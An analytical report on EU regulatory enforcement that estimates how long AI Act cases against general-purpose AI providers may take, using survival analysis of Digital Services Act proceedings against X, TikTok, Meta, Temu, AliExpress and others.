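# Forecasting how fast the EU's AI Office will enforce, from the length of Digital Services Act cases

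## The two laws and the stages of an enforcement case

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces both the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, and the AI Act, which governs artificial intelligence. It has been opening DSA cases since December 2023. Part of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine them only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It has not yet fined any of them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and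 could open proceedings that month. No AI Act case has finished, so the DSA record is the nearest substitute for judging how long one will take.

### What each law requires

The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each such service, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company. Under the final text, published by the Council of the European Union in 2022, the company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The company must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, and pay for an independent audit every year.

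The Digital Services Act also imposes narrower duties. A very large platform must offer at least one version of its feed that does not rely on profiling the user, keep a searchable public archive of its advertisements, and give vetted researchers access to data. An official can check the archive by trying to search it, but it is much harder to settle whether a platform did enough to protect teenagers, which is a matter of judgement.

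The AI Act also has a general tier and a stricter one. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models get some relief. The stricter tier adds duties for models capable enough to be classed as having systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), though the Commission is reviewing that threshold.

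*Article 55*, a copy of the legal text hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets out the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. It may rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. Incident reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Under the Act, any mention of the AI Office counts as a mention of the Commission, so the two names refer to the same enforcer.

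Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the Act's enforcement. OpenAI will soon answer to the Commission under both laws. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, which brought the number of designated services to 28. OpenAI must meet the platform duties by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

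### From the first questions to a final decision

Before formal proceedings open, a case usually starts with a request for information, in which the regulator demands documents or answers by a set date. Under the DSA, the Commission can send a simple request or adopt a formal decision. It can fine a company for a misleading answer to either, but it can fine a company for not answering only after a formal decision. Under the AI Act, refusing an information request is on its own grounds for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

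Many requests lead to no visible case. The European Commission's public list of its DSA actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows three requests to Amazon between November 2023 and July 2024 and no proceedings since.

The opening of proceedings is the formal start. The Commission announces which breaches it suspects, and each suspected breach is an allegation in the sense used from here on. An opening is not a finding that the company broke the law. What it does, under the DSA, is make stronger tools available, among them interim measures, which are urgent orders the Commission can issue before it decides the case. (The AI Act lets it order these even before an opening.)

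If the evidence supports the suspected breach, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings, which set out its provisional view of the breach and the remedies it is considering. The company can then consult the Commission's file and reply in writing. It gets at least 14 days under the DSA and at least 21 under the AI Act's procedural rules (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026). Under the DSA, the Commission may base its final decision only on objections the company has been able to answer, so a serious new allegation late in a case probably means another round of findings and replies.

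There are three ways for a case to end:

- The company offers commitments, and the Commission makes them legally binding and drops that part of the case. The law professor Steve Peers describes this as in effect a settlement. The AI Act has its own version for models with systemic risk: the offer comes during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
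- The Commission adopts a non-compliance decision, usually with a fine, which can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the DSA and 3% (or €15 million, if that is higher) under the AI Act.
- The Commission finds no grounds for such a decision and closes the case.

Real cases are messier than this sequence. On the same day in June 2025, the Commission accepted binding commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress on some allegations and sent it preliminary findings on others. More than a year later, the second group ended in a €550 million fine. The AliExpress case therefore has at least two correct durations, and a count that allows only one per company will be misleading.

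After a final decision, the company may have to submit a plan to remedy the breach, as X and Temu both did after their fines. It can also challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. These later stages fall outside the question here, which is how long the Commission takes to get from opening a case to preliminary findings, and from opening to a final outcome, whether that is commitments, a non-compliance decision or closure.

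This report measures the length of a case from the opening of proceedings, because an opening has one public date and both laws provide for it. Starting from the first request for information would capture more of the work, but companies often receive several requests on different subjects, and it is not always clear which of them led to the case. Measuring from the opening leaves out anything the Commission does beforehand. That may matter more under the AI Act, since the Commission can use its investigative powers over models without opening proceedings.

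### No deadline in either law

Neither law obliges the Commission to finish a case by a particular date. The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against AliExpress under Digital Services Act* (2024) states that the DSA sets no legal deadline for ending proceedings, and that their length depends on factors such as the complexity of the case, how far the company cooperates and how it uses its rights of defence. The AI Act's procedural rules give companies a time limit for replying and a page limit (50, without annexes), but they set no date by which the Commission must decide. The article on fines, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, has no such date either.

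Both laws have a limitation period, after which the Commission can no longer impose a fine. It runs for five years from the breach, or from the day a continuing breach stops. Each step in an investigation, even a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. For a breach that ended in August 2026, that maximum would be reached no earlier than August 2036, which is too late to help forecast whether a fine is more likely in 2027 or 2029.

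In April 2025 Liesbet Sommen, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission when its investigations into X, TikTok, Meta and others would finish (Sommen, 2025, *Timeframe for the investigations into online platforms under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission's executive vice-president replied that the open investigations were a priority and mentioned due process and the complexity of the cases, but gave no date (Virkkunen, 2025, *Parliamentary question*).

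Because the law sets no time limit, a forecaster has to spread the probability of a decision over years, and the main evidence for how to spread it is how long earlier cases took. With a twelve-month limit, a forecaster could put most of the probability in the last few weeks before the deadline. A case that goes quiet for a year has missed no deadline, so the quiet is only weak evidence that the Commission has given up. The Commission also largely sets its own pace, so staffing, priorities and outside pressure can all change how long a case takes.

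### Learning from earlier cases

Suppose a family wants to know how long a builder will take to build their new kitchen. The builder's own estimate will be optimistic, so they ask ten earlier customers instead. Those ten kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to inform a forecast. Six are finished, after 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 weeks. The other four are still under way after 3, 12, 14 and 16 weeks. These four are censored cases, which means the family knows only the minimum time each will take.

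A better count includes every kitchen except the one in its third week, which started too recently to be of much use. Of the remaining nine, six were done within ten weeks. That share, two in three, is a base rate, meaning how often, or how soon, an outcome occurred in the reference class. Half of the nine jobs were done by week nine. The three unfinished jobs have all passed twelve weeks, and the family can't say when they will end. Averaging only the six finished kitchens gives seven and a half weeks, but that leaves out the slowest jobs because they are slow.

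The family might also prefer to hear only from customers who, like them, needed a kitchen wall moved. Those customers would be a closer match, but there might be only two of them to call. Every choice of reference class involves this trade-off between how similar the cases are and how many there are.

DSA cases have the same problem as the kitchens, but worse. By 6 November 2026 the European Commission had opened proceedings against twelve companies. It lists six final outcomes, each covering all or part of a case: three fines and three sets of binding commitments. Much of the rest is censored, including the proceedings opened against Meta in spring 2024, which have produced preliminary findings but no final decision. An average over only the finished cases would underestimate how long the Commission takes.

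### Why start with the DSA, and what could be wrong with it

The DSA is the natural first choice for comparison because the Commission enforces both laws, with similar steps in a similar order, and the rules on limitation periods match almost word for word. Both laws also require a company to assess the systemic risks of its own product and act on them, and the Commission then has to judge whether it did enough. EU competition cases would supply far more data, but they concern markets and prices and don't require officials to judge whether a risk assessment was good enough.

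Still, the comparison is uncertain, most obviously because there are so few cases. With six outcomes, one unusually fast settlement or one stubborn company can shift the typical length by months, and splitting the data by type of breach would leave only one or two cases in each group.

The evidence may also differ. A platform case can rely on risk reports, internal documents and tests of a publicly accessible service, while an AI Act case may depend on examining the model itself. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, officials can demand access to source code and to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The difference is one of degree, since the DSA also lets the Commission order a platform to give access to its algorithms and explain them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office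 Actually Have?* ranks the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. There is no record yet of how long it takes to use these powers in a contested case.

Politics may also slow enforcement, though this is disputed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the new powers could worsen already tense relations between the Commission and American AI companies. Newman (2025), in *EU’s X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics*, reported a general view that the Commission was being cautious with X to appease the Trump administration, but argued that procedure was the real cause of the delay. The question is hard to settle from the DSA record, because five of its six final outcomes concern companies that Peers lists as Chinese (AliExpress, Temu and TikTok),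 and the only American company is X. If politics does slow cases against American firms, a base rate that relies on the finished cases will be too fast for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American.

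## How long Digital Services Act cases have taken

By 6 November 2026 the European Commission had opened 16 proceedings under the DSA. Including those still running, proceedings typically take ten to fifteen months to reach their first preliminary findings. A little under half lead to a fine within 858 days, or about 28 months. Both estimates are based on so few cases that leaving one out can change them substantially.

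Most of the dates come from the European Commission's public list of its DSA actions, which runs to 6 November. Its press releases add three later events:

- On 17 November the Commission sent the shopping platform Temu a second set of preliminary findings, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.
- On 30 November it made binding a set of promises from Meta about tools for reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. This is the seventh final outcome under the DSA, and the first for Meta.
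- On 3 December it sent Meta new findings about scam advertisements, in the proceeding it had opened in April 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

In the table, the number after each opening date is how many days had passed since the company's first information request. The number after each later date is how many days had passed since the opening. A dagger (†) marks findings whose place in the table is a guess.

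| Proceeding | First request | Opening | Preliminary findings | Commitments | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 Oct 2023 | 18 Dec 2023 (67) | 12 Jul 2024 (207) | – | 5 Dec 2025 (718) |
| TikTok, main case | 19 Oct 2023 | 19 Feb 2024 (123) | 15 May 2025 (451), 24 Oct 2025 (613), 6 Feb 2026 (718), 24 Jul 2026 (886), 6 Nov 2026 (991) | 5 Dec 2025 (655) | – |
| AliExpress | 6 Nov 2023 | 14 Mar 2024 (129) | 18 Jun 2025 (461) | 18 Jun 2025 (461) | 20 Jul 2026 (858) |
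| TikTok Lite | 19 Oct 2023 | 22 Apr 2024 (186) | – | 5 Aug 2024 (105) | – |
| Meta, April 2024 case | 19 Oct 2023 | 30 Apr 2024 (194) | 24 Oct 2025 (542), 3 Dec 2026 (947) | 30 Nov 2026 (944) | – |
| Meta, May 2024 case | 19 Oct 2023 | 16 May 2024 (210) | 29 Apr 2026 (713)†, 10 Jul 2026 (785)† | – | – |
| Temu | 28 Jun 2024 | 31 Oct 2024 (125) | 28 Jul 2025 (270), 17 Nov 2026 (747)† | – | 28 May 2026 (574) |
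| TikTok, elections | 19 Oct 2023 | 17 Dec 2024 (425) | – | – | – |
| Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos (three proceedings) | 13 Jun 2024 | 27 May 2025 (348) | 26 Mar 2026 (303) | – | – |
| XNXX | none listed | 27 May 2025 | 26 Mar 2026 (303) | – | – |
| X, Grok | 12 Oct 2023 | 26 Jan 2026 (837) | – | – | – |
| Shein | 28 Jun 2024 | 17 Feb 2026 (599) | – | – | – |
| Snapchat | 10 Nov 2023 | 26 Mar 2026 (867) | – | – | – |
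| Booking.com | 18 Jan 2024 | 21 Oct 2026 (1,007) | – | – | – |

### Matching the findings to the cases

The Commission's list groups events by service and doesn't show which findings belong to which proceeding. This doesn't matter for most companies, because they have only one proceeding, but TikTok has had three.

The Commission opened three cases against TikTok in 2024. The April case, about the TikTok Lite app, ended that August. Cnam, a French higher-education institution, lists it as closed in its *Summary of the formal proceedings launched within the DSA framework*. The December case is about the Romanian presidential election. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* reported in October 2026 that the Commission was asking TikTok for more evidence, so that case was still at the fact-gathering stage after almost 22 months.

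By elimination, the findings of July and November 2026 belong to the February 2024 case. The July findings concern minors' accounts, and the November findings concern "rabbit holes", where the feed keeps serving the same troubling content. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reported that the Commission places both in the same proceedings as its February 2026 findings on addictive design. The subjects also fit, because the Commission's initial concerns in the case included the protection of minors, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, according to PYMNTS's *TikTok Vows to Keep Minors Safe After EU Announces Probe*.

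The Commission's list omits the preliminary findings against XVideos and shows only that the case opened in May 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission preliminarily found XVideos in breach of the Digital Services Act* dates the findings to 26 March 2026, the same day as those against the other three pornography sites. A notice from the Commission's office in Bulgaria also names XVideos among the four (European Commission, 2026). Including the XVideos findings changes the typical time to first findings by about five months.

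The list has a similar gap for Meta. It shows the July 2026 findings under only one of Meta's two services, but MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported that they covered the addictive design of both Instagram and Facebook. The table places these and the April 2026 findings under Meta's May 2024 case. The estimates below would be the same if the findings belonged to the April 2024 case.

Temu's second findings might belong to its 2024 case or to a newer one. If they belong to the 2024 case, that case continued after the fine, so a case marked "fined" may not be finished. The January 2026 entry for X, on its Grok chatbot and recommender systems, is listed as an investigation, but this report counts it as an opening.

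### The wait before a case opens

The Commission opened its first case, against X, 67 days after its first request to the company. The gap was 125 days for Temu and 194 for Meta. It was much longer in the more recent cases, at 867 days for Snapchat and 1,007 for Booking.com.

These numbers cover only the services that had a case. By 6 November 2026 the Commission had sent published requests to 23 services and had opened proceedings involving 12 of them. A thirteenth service, XNXX, had a case but no published request. The 11 services with a request but no case include YouTube, Apple's App Store and Amazon's store. All 11 received their first request by 18 January 2024, so they had gone at least 1,023 days without a case.

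Leaving out the 11 services that received a request but have no case makes the Commission look much quicker than it is. Among the 12 services with a case, the average wait from first request to proceedings was 362 days. Among all 23, nine faced proceedings within a year of their first request, and the share took 1,007 days to pass half. Estimates of whether a request will lead to a case should therefore count all 23, while estimates of how long a case lasts once it has opened can leave out the 11 that have none.

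Even the count of 23 depends on what a request means. On 18 January 2024 the Commission sent requests to 17 services at once. Google Maps, Google Shopping, Pinterest and Zalando have received no other published request, and a mass mailing is weak evidence that the Commission suspected any of them in particular. Without those four, 12 of 19 services faced proceedings, and the median wait falls from 1,007 days to 599. (The median is the point by which half the group has had the outcome.)

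The first request may also have little to do with the eventual case. Booking.com received its first request in that same mailing, and its last one before the case opened came in September 2025. TikTok had been answering requests for six months when the Commission opened the TikTok Lite case. Measured from the last request before the opening, the wait ranges from five days for TikTok Lite to 393 days for Booking.com.

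For the three fined companies, the average time to a fine was 717 days from the opening and moderately longer, 824 days, from the first request. The estimates below count from the opening.

### One case can move at several speeds

TikTok's main case shows why the choice of unit matters as well. It has produced five sets of preliminary findings, each on a different allegation:

| Allegation | Days from opening to findings | Final outcome |
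|---|---|---|
| Advertising archive | 451 | Commitments on day 655 |
| Researchers' access to data | 613 | None yet |
| Addictive design | 718 | None yet |
| Minors' accounts | 886 | None yet |
| "Rabbit holes" in the feed | 991 | None yet |

The proceeding took 451 days to reach preliminary findings if it is counted as one case. Counting each allegation separately gives five durations, which average 732 days. Both counts are correct, but the first is useful for forecasting when the Commission will put any formal accusation in writing, and the second for forecasting when it will do so for a particular breach.

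Meta's April 2024 case has split in the same way. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the October 2025 findings covered both researchers' access to data and the tools for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions. The Commission has not announced an outcome on researchers' access. It closed the allegation about the tools by accepting Meta's commitments on day 944, and three days later issued its first findings on scam advertisements in the same case.

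The Commission has issued 17 sets of preliminary findings across all the proceedings. The median time from opening to findings was 542 days. That is too low an estimate for allegations in general, because it excludes those that have not yet led to findings.

The calculations below count proceedings, each once for its first preliminary findings and once for a fine. A full count by allegation would be better, but it would depend on how the person counting separates one allegation from another. For example, the protection of minors looked like one concern in TikTok's case in February 2024, but by November 2026 it had contributed to three separate sets of findings. Proceedings are easier to count consistently. Counting by service would enter the same cases twice, because Facebook and Instagram share their proceedings.

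### How long the first findings take

The kitchen example left out the job in its third week because it had started too recently to be very informative. A survival curve can include such cases by counting each one for as long as it has been running, then dropping it from the calculation without treating it as finished.

The calculation goes through the days on which something happened. On each of those days, it takes the cases that were still waiting and works out what share of them got past that day without findings. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated share of all cases still waiting. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, and its formula is

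$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of cases still waiting just before day $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that received findings on that day.

The calculation follows cases up to 6 November 2026, because the Commission's list covers every service up to then. Two of the 16 proceedings drop out before day 207, when X became the first to receive findings. Booking.com's case was only 16 days old at the cutoff, and TikTok Lite's ended in commitments on day 105 without findings. Of the remaining 14 cases, 13 (92.9%) still had no findings just after X received its own.

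Snapchat's and Shein's cases were only 225 and 262 days old, so they drop out of the count next. That leaves 11 cases on day 270, when Temu received findings. The other ten were still without findings after that day, so the estimated share of cases without findings falls from 92.9% to 84.4% (92.9% × 10/11). X's Grok case drops out at 284 days, leaving nine cases on day 303, when all four pornography sites received findings. The other five were still without findings, so the share falls to 46.9% (84.4% × 5/9).

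| Day | Findings against | Cases still waiting before | Share still without findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | X | 14 | 92.9% |
| 270 | Temu | 11 | 84.4% |
| 303 | Four pornography sites | 9 | 46.9% |
| 451 | TikTok, main case | 5 | 37.5% |
| 461 | AliExpress | 4 | 28.1% |
| 542 | Meta, April 2024 case | 3 | 18.8% |

The table ends at day 542 because only two proceedings were left after that, too few to say anything useful.

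The share of cases still waiting for first findings falls below half on day 303, so the median wait is 303 days, or about ten months. But it falls only just below half, and it does so because four cases had the same result on the same day. If XVideos's findings are left as missing, 56.3% of cases are still waiting after day 303, and the median becomes 451 days.

The four cases are also barely independent of one another. The Commission opened them together over the same suspected failures to protect minors (Lacourt, 2025, *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*), and later issued all four sets of findings together. Whatever made one case take 303 days probably affected the other three. If the four count as one case, there are 13 proceedings and the median is 461 days.

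Moving the end date has a similar effect. If the Commission issued no first findings in any case between 6 November and 5 December, X's Grok case would pass its 303rd day without findings, raising the share still waiting after that day to 51.1%. The median would jump from 303 days to 451, even though nothing new had happened in any case.

About 15 months is a better starting estimate than ten for a new case against one company, because the ten-month figure depends on counting one coordinated action as four independent ones. Findings can still arrive within ten months, as they did for X and Temu.

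### How long a fine takes

The Commission has issued three DSA fines: €120 million for X, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress (Jahangir, 2026). It fined Temu 574 days after opening proceedings, X after 718 days and AliExpress after 858. The average is 717 days, or about two years, but the AliExpress case took 284 days longer than the Temu case.

The average is too low because it includes only the cases that have already ended in a fine. The Commission opened seven proceedings between December 2023 and the end of October 2024. Three led to fines, and TikTok Lite ended in commitments. The remaining three, TikTok's main case and Meta's two, had no fine by 6 November 2026, after 991, 920 and 904 days. Each had already lasted longer than the slowest fined case. They may never lead to fines, but any that do will raise the average.

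The survival curve for fines uses the same method as the one for findings. The cases against the pornography sites drop out of the curve at 528 days, before the first fine, and TikTok's election case drops out at 689 days.

| Day | Fine against | Cases still waiting before | Share still without a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 574 | Temu | 7 | 85.7% |
| 718 | X | 5 | 68.6% |
| 858 | AliExpress | 4 | 51.4% |

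An estimated 48.6% of proceedings have led to a fine by day 858. This is below half, so there is no median time to a fine yet. If the cutoff is 5 December instead, and no fine is issued in the meantime, the estimate falls to 46.4%. The difference comes entirely from TikTok's election case, which reaches 718 days on 5 December and so counts among the cases still pending at the age at which X was fined.

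If the Commission had fined Meta the next day in the May 2024 case, the median would have been 934 days, more than two and a half years. The median could also be lower if the Commission issues fines in several of the newer cases first.

Splitting the wait into two stages gives another reason to doubt the two-year figure. The second stage, from first findings to fine, took 304 days for Temu, 397 for AliExpress and 511 for X. TikTok's main case had gone 540 days since its first findings without a fine, and Meta's April 2024 case had gone 378. With the open cases included, the median for this stage is 511 days. Adding the first-stage median of 461 days gives 972 days, well over two years, though this is only a rough check because medians don't strictly add up.

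Once a company has received preliminary findings, the time since those findings matters more for a forecast than the time since the case opened. None of the three companies was fined within ten months of its first findings. By 6 November, the four pornography sites had waited 225 days since theirs, so they would not yet have been fined even if their cases had moved as fast as Temu's.

### Commitments are another way out

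Commitments ended the TikTok Lite case on day 105. Statisticians call this a competing outcome, meaning an event that prevents the one being studied, which here is a fine. The curve for fines instead treats the case as if it had dropped out of sight that day and could still have led to a fine later, like any other case of the same age.

On day 105, one of the 15 running cases ended in commitments, so 14/15 of the cases could still lead to a fine. Multiplying 48.6% by 14/15 corrects for this and gives 45.3% fined by day 858. Three of the seven proceedings opened by the end of October 2024 led to a fine, which is 43%, nearly the same result without any modelling.

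The other commitments ended only part of a case. AliExpress made commitments on day 461 and was still fined on day 858. The fine ended the rest of the investigation, according to Tar (2026), *AliExpress fined record €550m as EU Commission closes illegal products probe*. TikTok's commitments on its advertising archive left four other allegations open, and Meta's commitments left open at least the allegation about scam advertisements. Commitments are therefore poor evidence that a company has escaped a fine, unless they cover the whole case.

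Commitments matter when forecasting the first final outcome of any kind. The Commission has accepted them four times, after 105, 461, 655 and 944 days. The next table counts only the first final outcome in each proceeding, so it includes AliExpress's commitments but not its later fine. It excludes Meta's commitments, which came after 6 November.

| Day | First final outcome | Cases still waiting before | Commitments so far | Fine so far | Neither |
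|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | TikTok Lite, commitments | 15 | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| 461 | AliExpress, commitments | 11 | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| 574 | Temu, fine | 6 | 15% | 14% | 71% |
| 655 | TikTok, commitments | 5 | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 718 | X, fine | 3 | 29% | 33% | 38% |

By this measure, half of the proceedings have some final outcome by day 718. "About two years" is therefore a reasonable estimate for the first final outcome, but too short for a fine. A forecast question about "a decision" could mean either a first final outcome or a fine, and the answers differ by many months.

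No case in the list has ended in the third possible way, closure for lack of grounds. This could mean that the Commission opens only strong cases, or that weak cases stay open without any public step. TikTok's election case has produced no findings in almost two years, but the October 2026 request for more evidence suggests that the Commission is still working on it.

### How much one case can change

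A simple test is to remove each case in turn and repeat the calculation. For six of the 16 proceedings (X, Temu and the four pornography sites), removing just that one raises the median time to first findings from 303 days to 451.

The estimate for fines is just as sensitive. With all 16 proceedings, 48.6% lead to a fine by day 858. These are the results with one case removed:

| Case removed | Share fined by day 858 |
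|---|---|
| X or AliExpress | 38% |
| Temu | 40% |
| TikTok's main case, or either Meta case | 58% |

In the last row, the curve does reach half, giving a median of 858 days. Whether a median exists therefore depends on whether Meta's two proceedings, opened 16 days apart, count as one case or two.

A 95% confidence interval for the 48.6% runs from 19% to 88% (using Greenwood's formula on a log-log scale). Even this wide range depends on the cases being independent, which they are not, because the same officials handle many of them and a decision in one case can settle a legal question for the next.

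A single announcement about the four pornography sites could soon change the estimate for fines, as the sites already changed the one for findings. If the Commission fined all four on 31 January 2027, 614 days after opening their cases, and issued no other fines before then, the median time to a fine, which has not yet been reached, would be 718 days. If it issued no fines by that date, the estimated share fined by day 858 would fall to 43%.

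All three fines also come from proceedings that the Commission opened by the end of October 2024, within eleven months of opening its first. The nine proceedings it has opened since had been running for at most 689 days on 6 November, less time than X's case took to reach a fine. We therefore can't yet tell from the fines whether the Commission has become faster or slower with practice.

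## Why some platform cases moved quickly and others slowly

The Commission settled one DSA case in 105 days but took 991 days to issue preliminary findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes". The best explanation is how easily officials could see the suspected failing for themselves. They moved quickly when pornography sites let in any visitor who claimed to be an adult, and slowly when they had to judge whether a social network had done enough about scams or addictive design. A company's willingness to settle can also shorten a case, but it has done so dramatically only once.

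### The three fines

When the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, it suspected breaches in five areas. According to *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), these were the risks X posed to elections and public debate, its handling of users' reports of illegal content, its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. Less than seven months later, the Commission sent X findings on the checkmarks, the archive and researchers' access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for the same three breaches.

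Officials could establish much of this by using the service. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) gives several examples from the decision. X's archive made every user wait three minutes and 20 seconds for a report, even an empty one, because it ran the same two-second check 100 times. X's human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a verified account. By May 2024, X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data. The Commission called the breaches "self-explanatory", and Fabbri argues that outside researchers could in principle reach the same results.

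It is harder to explain why the fine took another 17 months. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) includes a dated history of the case, which allows a rough breakdown:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Findings to X's original deadline for replying | 12 Jul – 9 Aug 2024 | 28 |
| Two extensions of the deadline | 9 Aug – 26 Sep 2024 | 48 |
| X's reply to the fine | 26 Sep 2024 – 5 Dec 2025 | 435 |

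X's lawyers could read the full file only in a room at the Commission's offices, open to them for five working days in August 2024. They objected and asked for copies they could pass on to X. The Commission released 33 more documents and extended the deadline twice. It also had to consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, but the Board gave its views on 9 August, before X had replied.

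The history shows very little activity in the 435 days after X's reply. X asked for feedback in February 2025, and the Commission answered two days later that its investigation was continuing. In March, X and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came under a single parent company. That mattered because the Commission was holding X's owners responsible along with X. In June, the Commission sent questions about the change, and X answered within three weeks. In late November, new lawyers for X asked to see the file. The Commission refused and fined X a week after the request.

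The change of ownership could explain about three months at most, which leaves almost a year unexplained. Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s €120 Million X Decision* describes extensive exchanges between X and the Commission, but most of the dated ones took place before October 2024. Officials had to write a decision of more than 180 pages, and they may also have held it back for political reasons. We can't tell from the procedural history how much time either took.

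When the Commission fined X, it was still investigating illegal content and the manipulation of information on the platform, according to Pingen (2025) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. In January 2025, the Commission had ordered X to keep documents and asked for access to some of its technical interfaces. These steps don't appear in the decision's history of the case, so they probably belong to the part still open. By 6 November 2026, 1,054 days after the case opened, the Commission's list showed no findings on that part.

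The fine did not bring quick changes either. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing its archive and giving researchers access, and gave it six months to do the work. The Board had judged the plan insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

Temu received the fastest fine, €200 million after 574 days, partly because the Commission kept the decision narrow. The decision concerned only how Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products on its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own service. To check the assessment, an independent organisation bought products from Temu on the Commission's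 behalf and tested them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and product-safety authorities supported these findings.

Temu had put its risk estimate in writing, and officials could compare it with the results of test purchases. Without that evidence, the case could easily have been slow, because whether a risk assessment is good enough is a matter of judgement. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, observed that the Commission was looking at how platforms justify their assessments as well as the harm that follows.

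The "fastest fine", imposed on Temu, did not cover the company's safeguards. The European Commission addressed those almost six months later, in separate findings that Temu's product checks and penalties were ineffective and its content moderation was weak.

The €550 million fine for AliExpress covered both the risk assessment and the safeguards, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). AliExpress hadn't properly assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and it had overestimated how well its system found and removed illegal ones, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*.

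AliExpress had settled other allegations 13 months before the fine, on the day it received the findings that led to it. It reportedly plans to appeal, arguing that the fine is disproportionate and takes no account of its voluntary commitments, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). The fine came 397 days after the findings, compared with 304 days for Temu. A broader decision may well take longer to prepare, but two cases are too few to show this.

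### Settlements, fast and slow

TikTok Lite is the only DSA case that has ended within a year. It concerned a single feature, the "Task and Reward Programme", which rewarded users for completing tasks in a lighter version of the TikTok app. The European Commission's public list gives the sequence:

- **17 April 2024:** The Commission sent TikTok a request for information.
- **22 April:** It opened proceedings, demanded information by formal decision and told TikTok that it intended to impose interim measures.
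- **24 April:** The commissioner then in charge, Thierry Breton, issued a statement on TikTok's suspension of the feature.
- **5 August:** The Commission made TikTok's commitments binding.

TikTok stopped the disputed conduct within two days, before the Commission had imposed any measures. Its commitments took another 103 days to become binding, so a settlement in less than three months looks unlikely even when the company has already stopped the conduct.

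TikTok Lite is the only case on the list in which the Commission threatened interim measures, and the list includes no case in which it imposed them. In the case over the Romanian election, it took the milder step of ordering TikTok to keep documents. The threat over TikTok Lite probably worked because TikTok could switch off the feature without touching its main app. A company that had to suspend its main product might well fight instead, but there is no second case to test this.

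The other settlements took much longer. The Commission issued findings on TikTok's advertising archive in May 2025. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, TikTok agreed to show advertisements in full, as they appear in users' feeds, and to add search options and filters. The Commission accepted this offer on 5 December 2025, the same day it fined X, partly over a similar archive.

That makes X and TikTok useful to compare. Measured from the opening of each case, TikTok's settlement came only 63 days quicker than X's fine. The gap is wider when measured from each company's findings, at 204 days for TikTok and 511 for X, but X had received its findings ten months before TikTok did. Settling may therefore have saved less time than the wider gap suggests. The comparison is also inexact because the X decision dealt with checkmarks and researchers' access as well.

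Meta's settlement over its reporting and appeal tools was slower still. It came 402 days after the findings, longer than Temu waited between findings and fine. Meta then has four months to carry out its promises, according to the European Commission.

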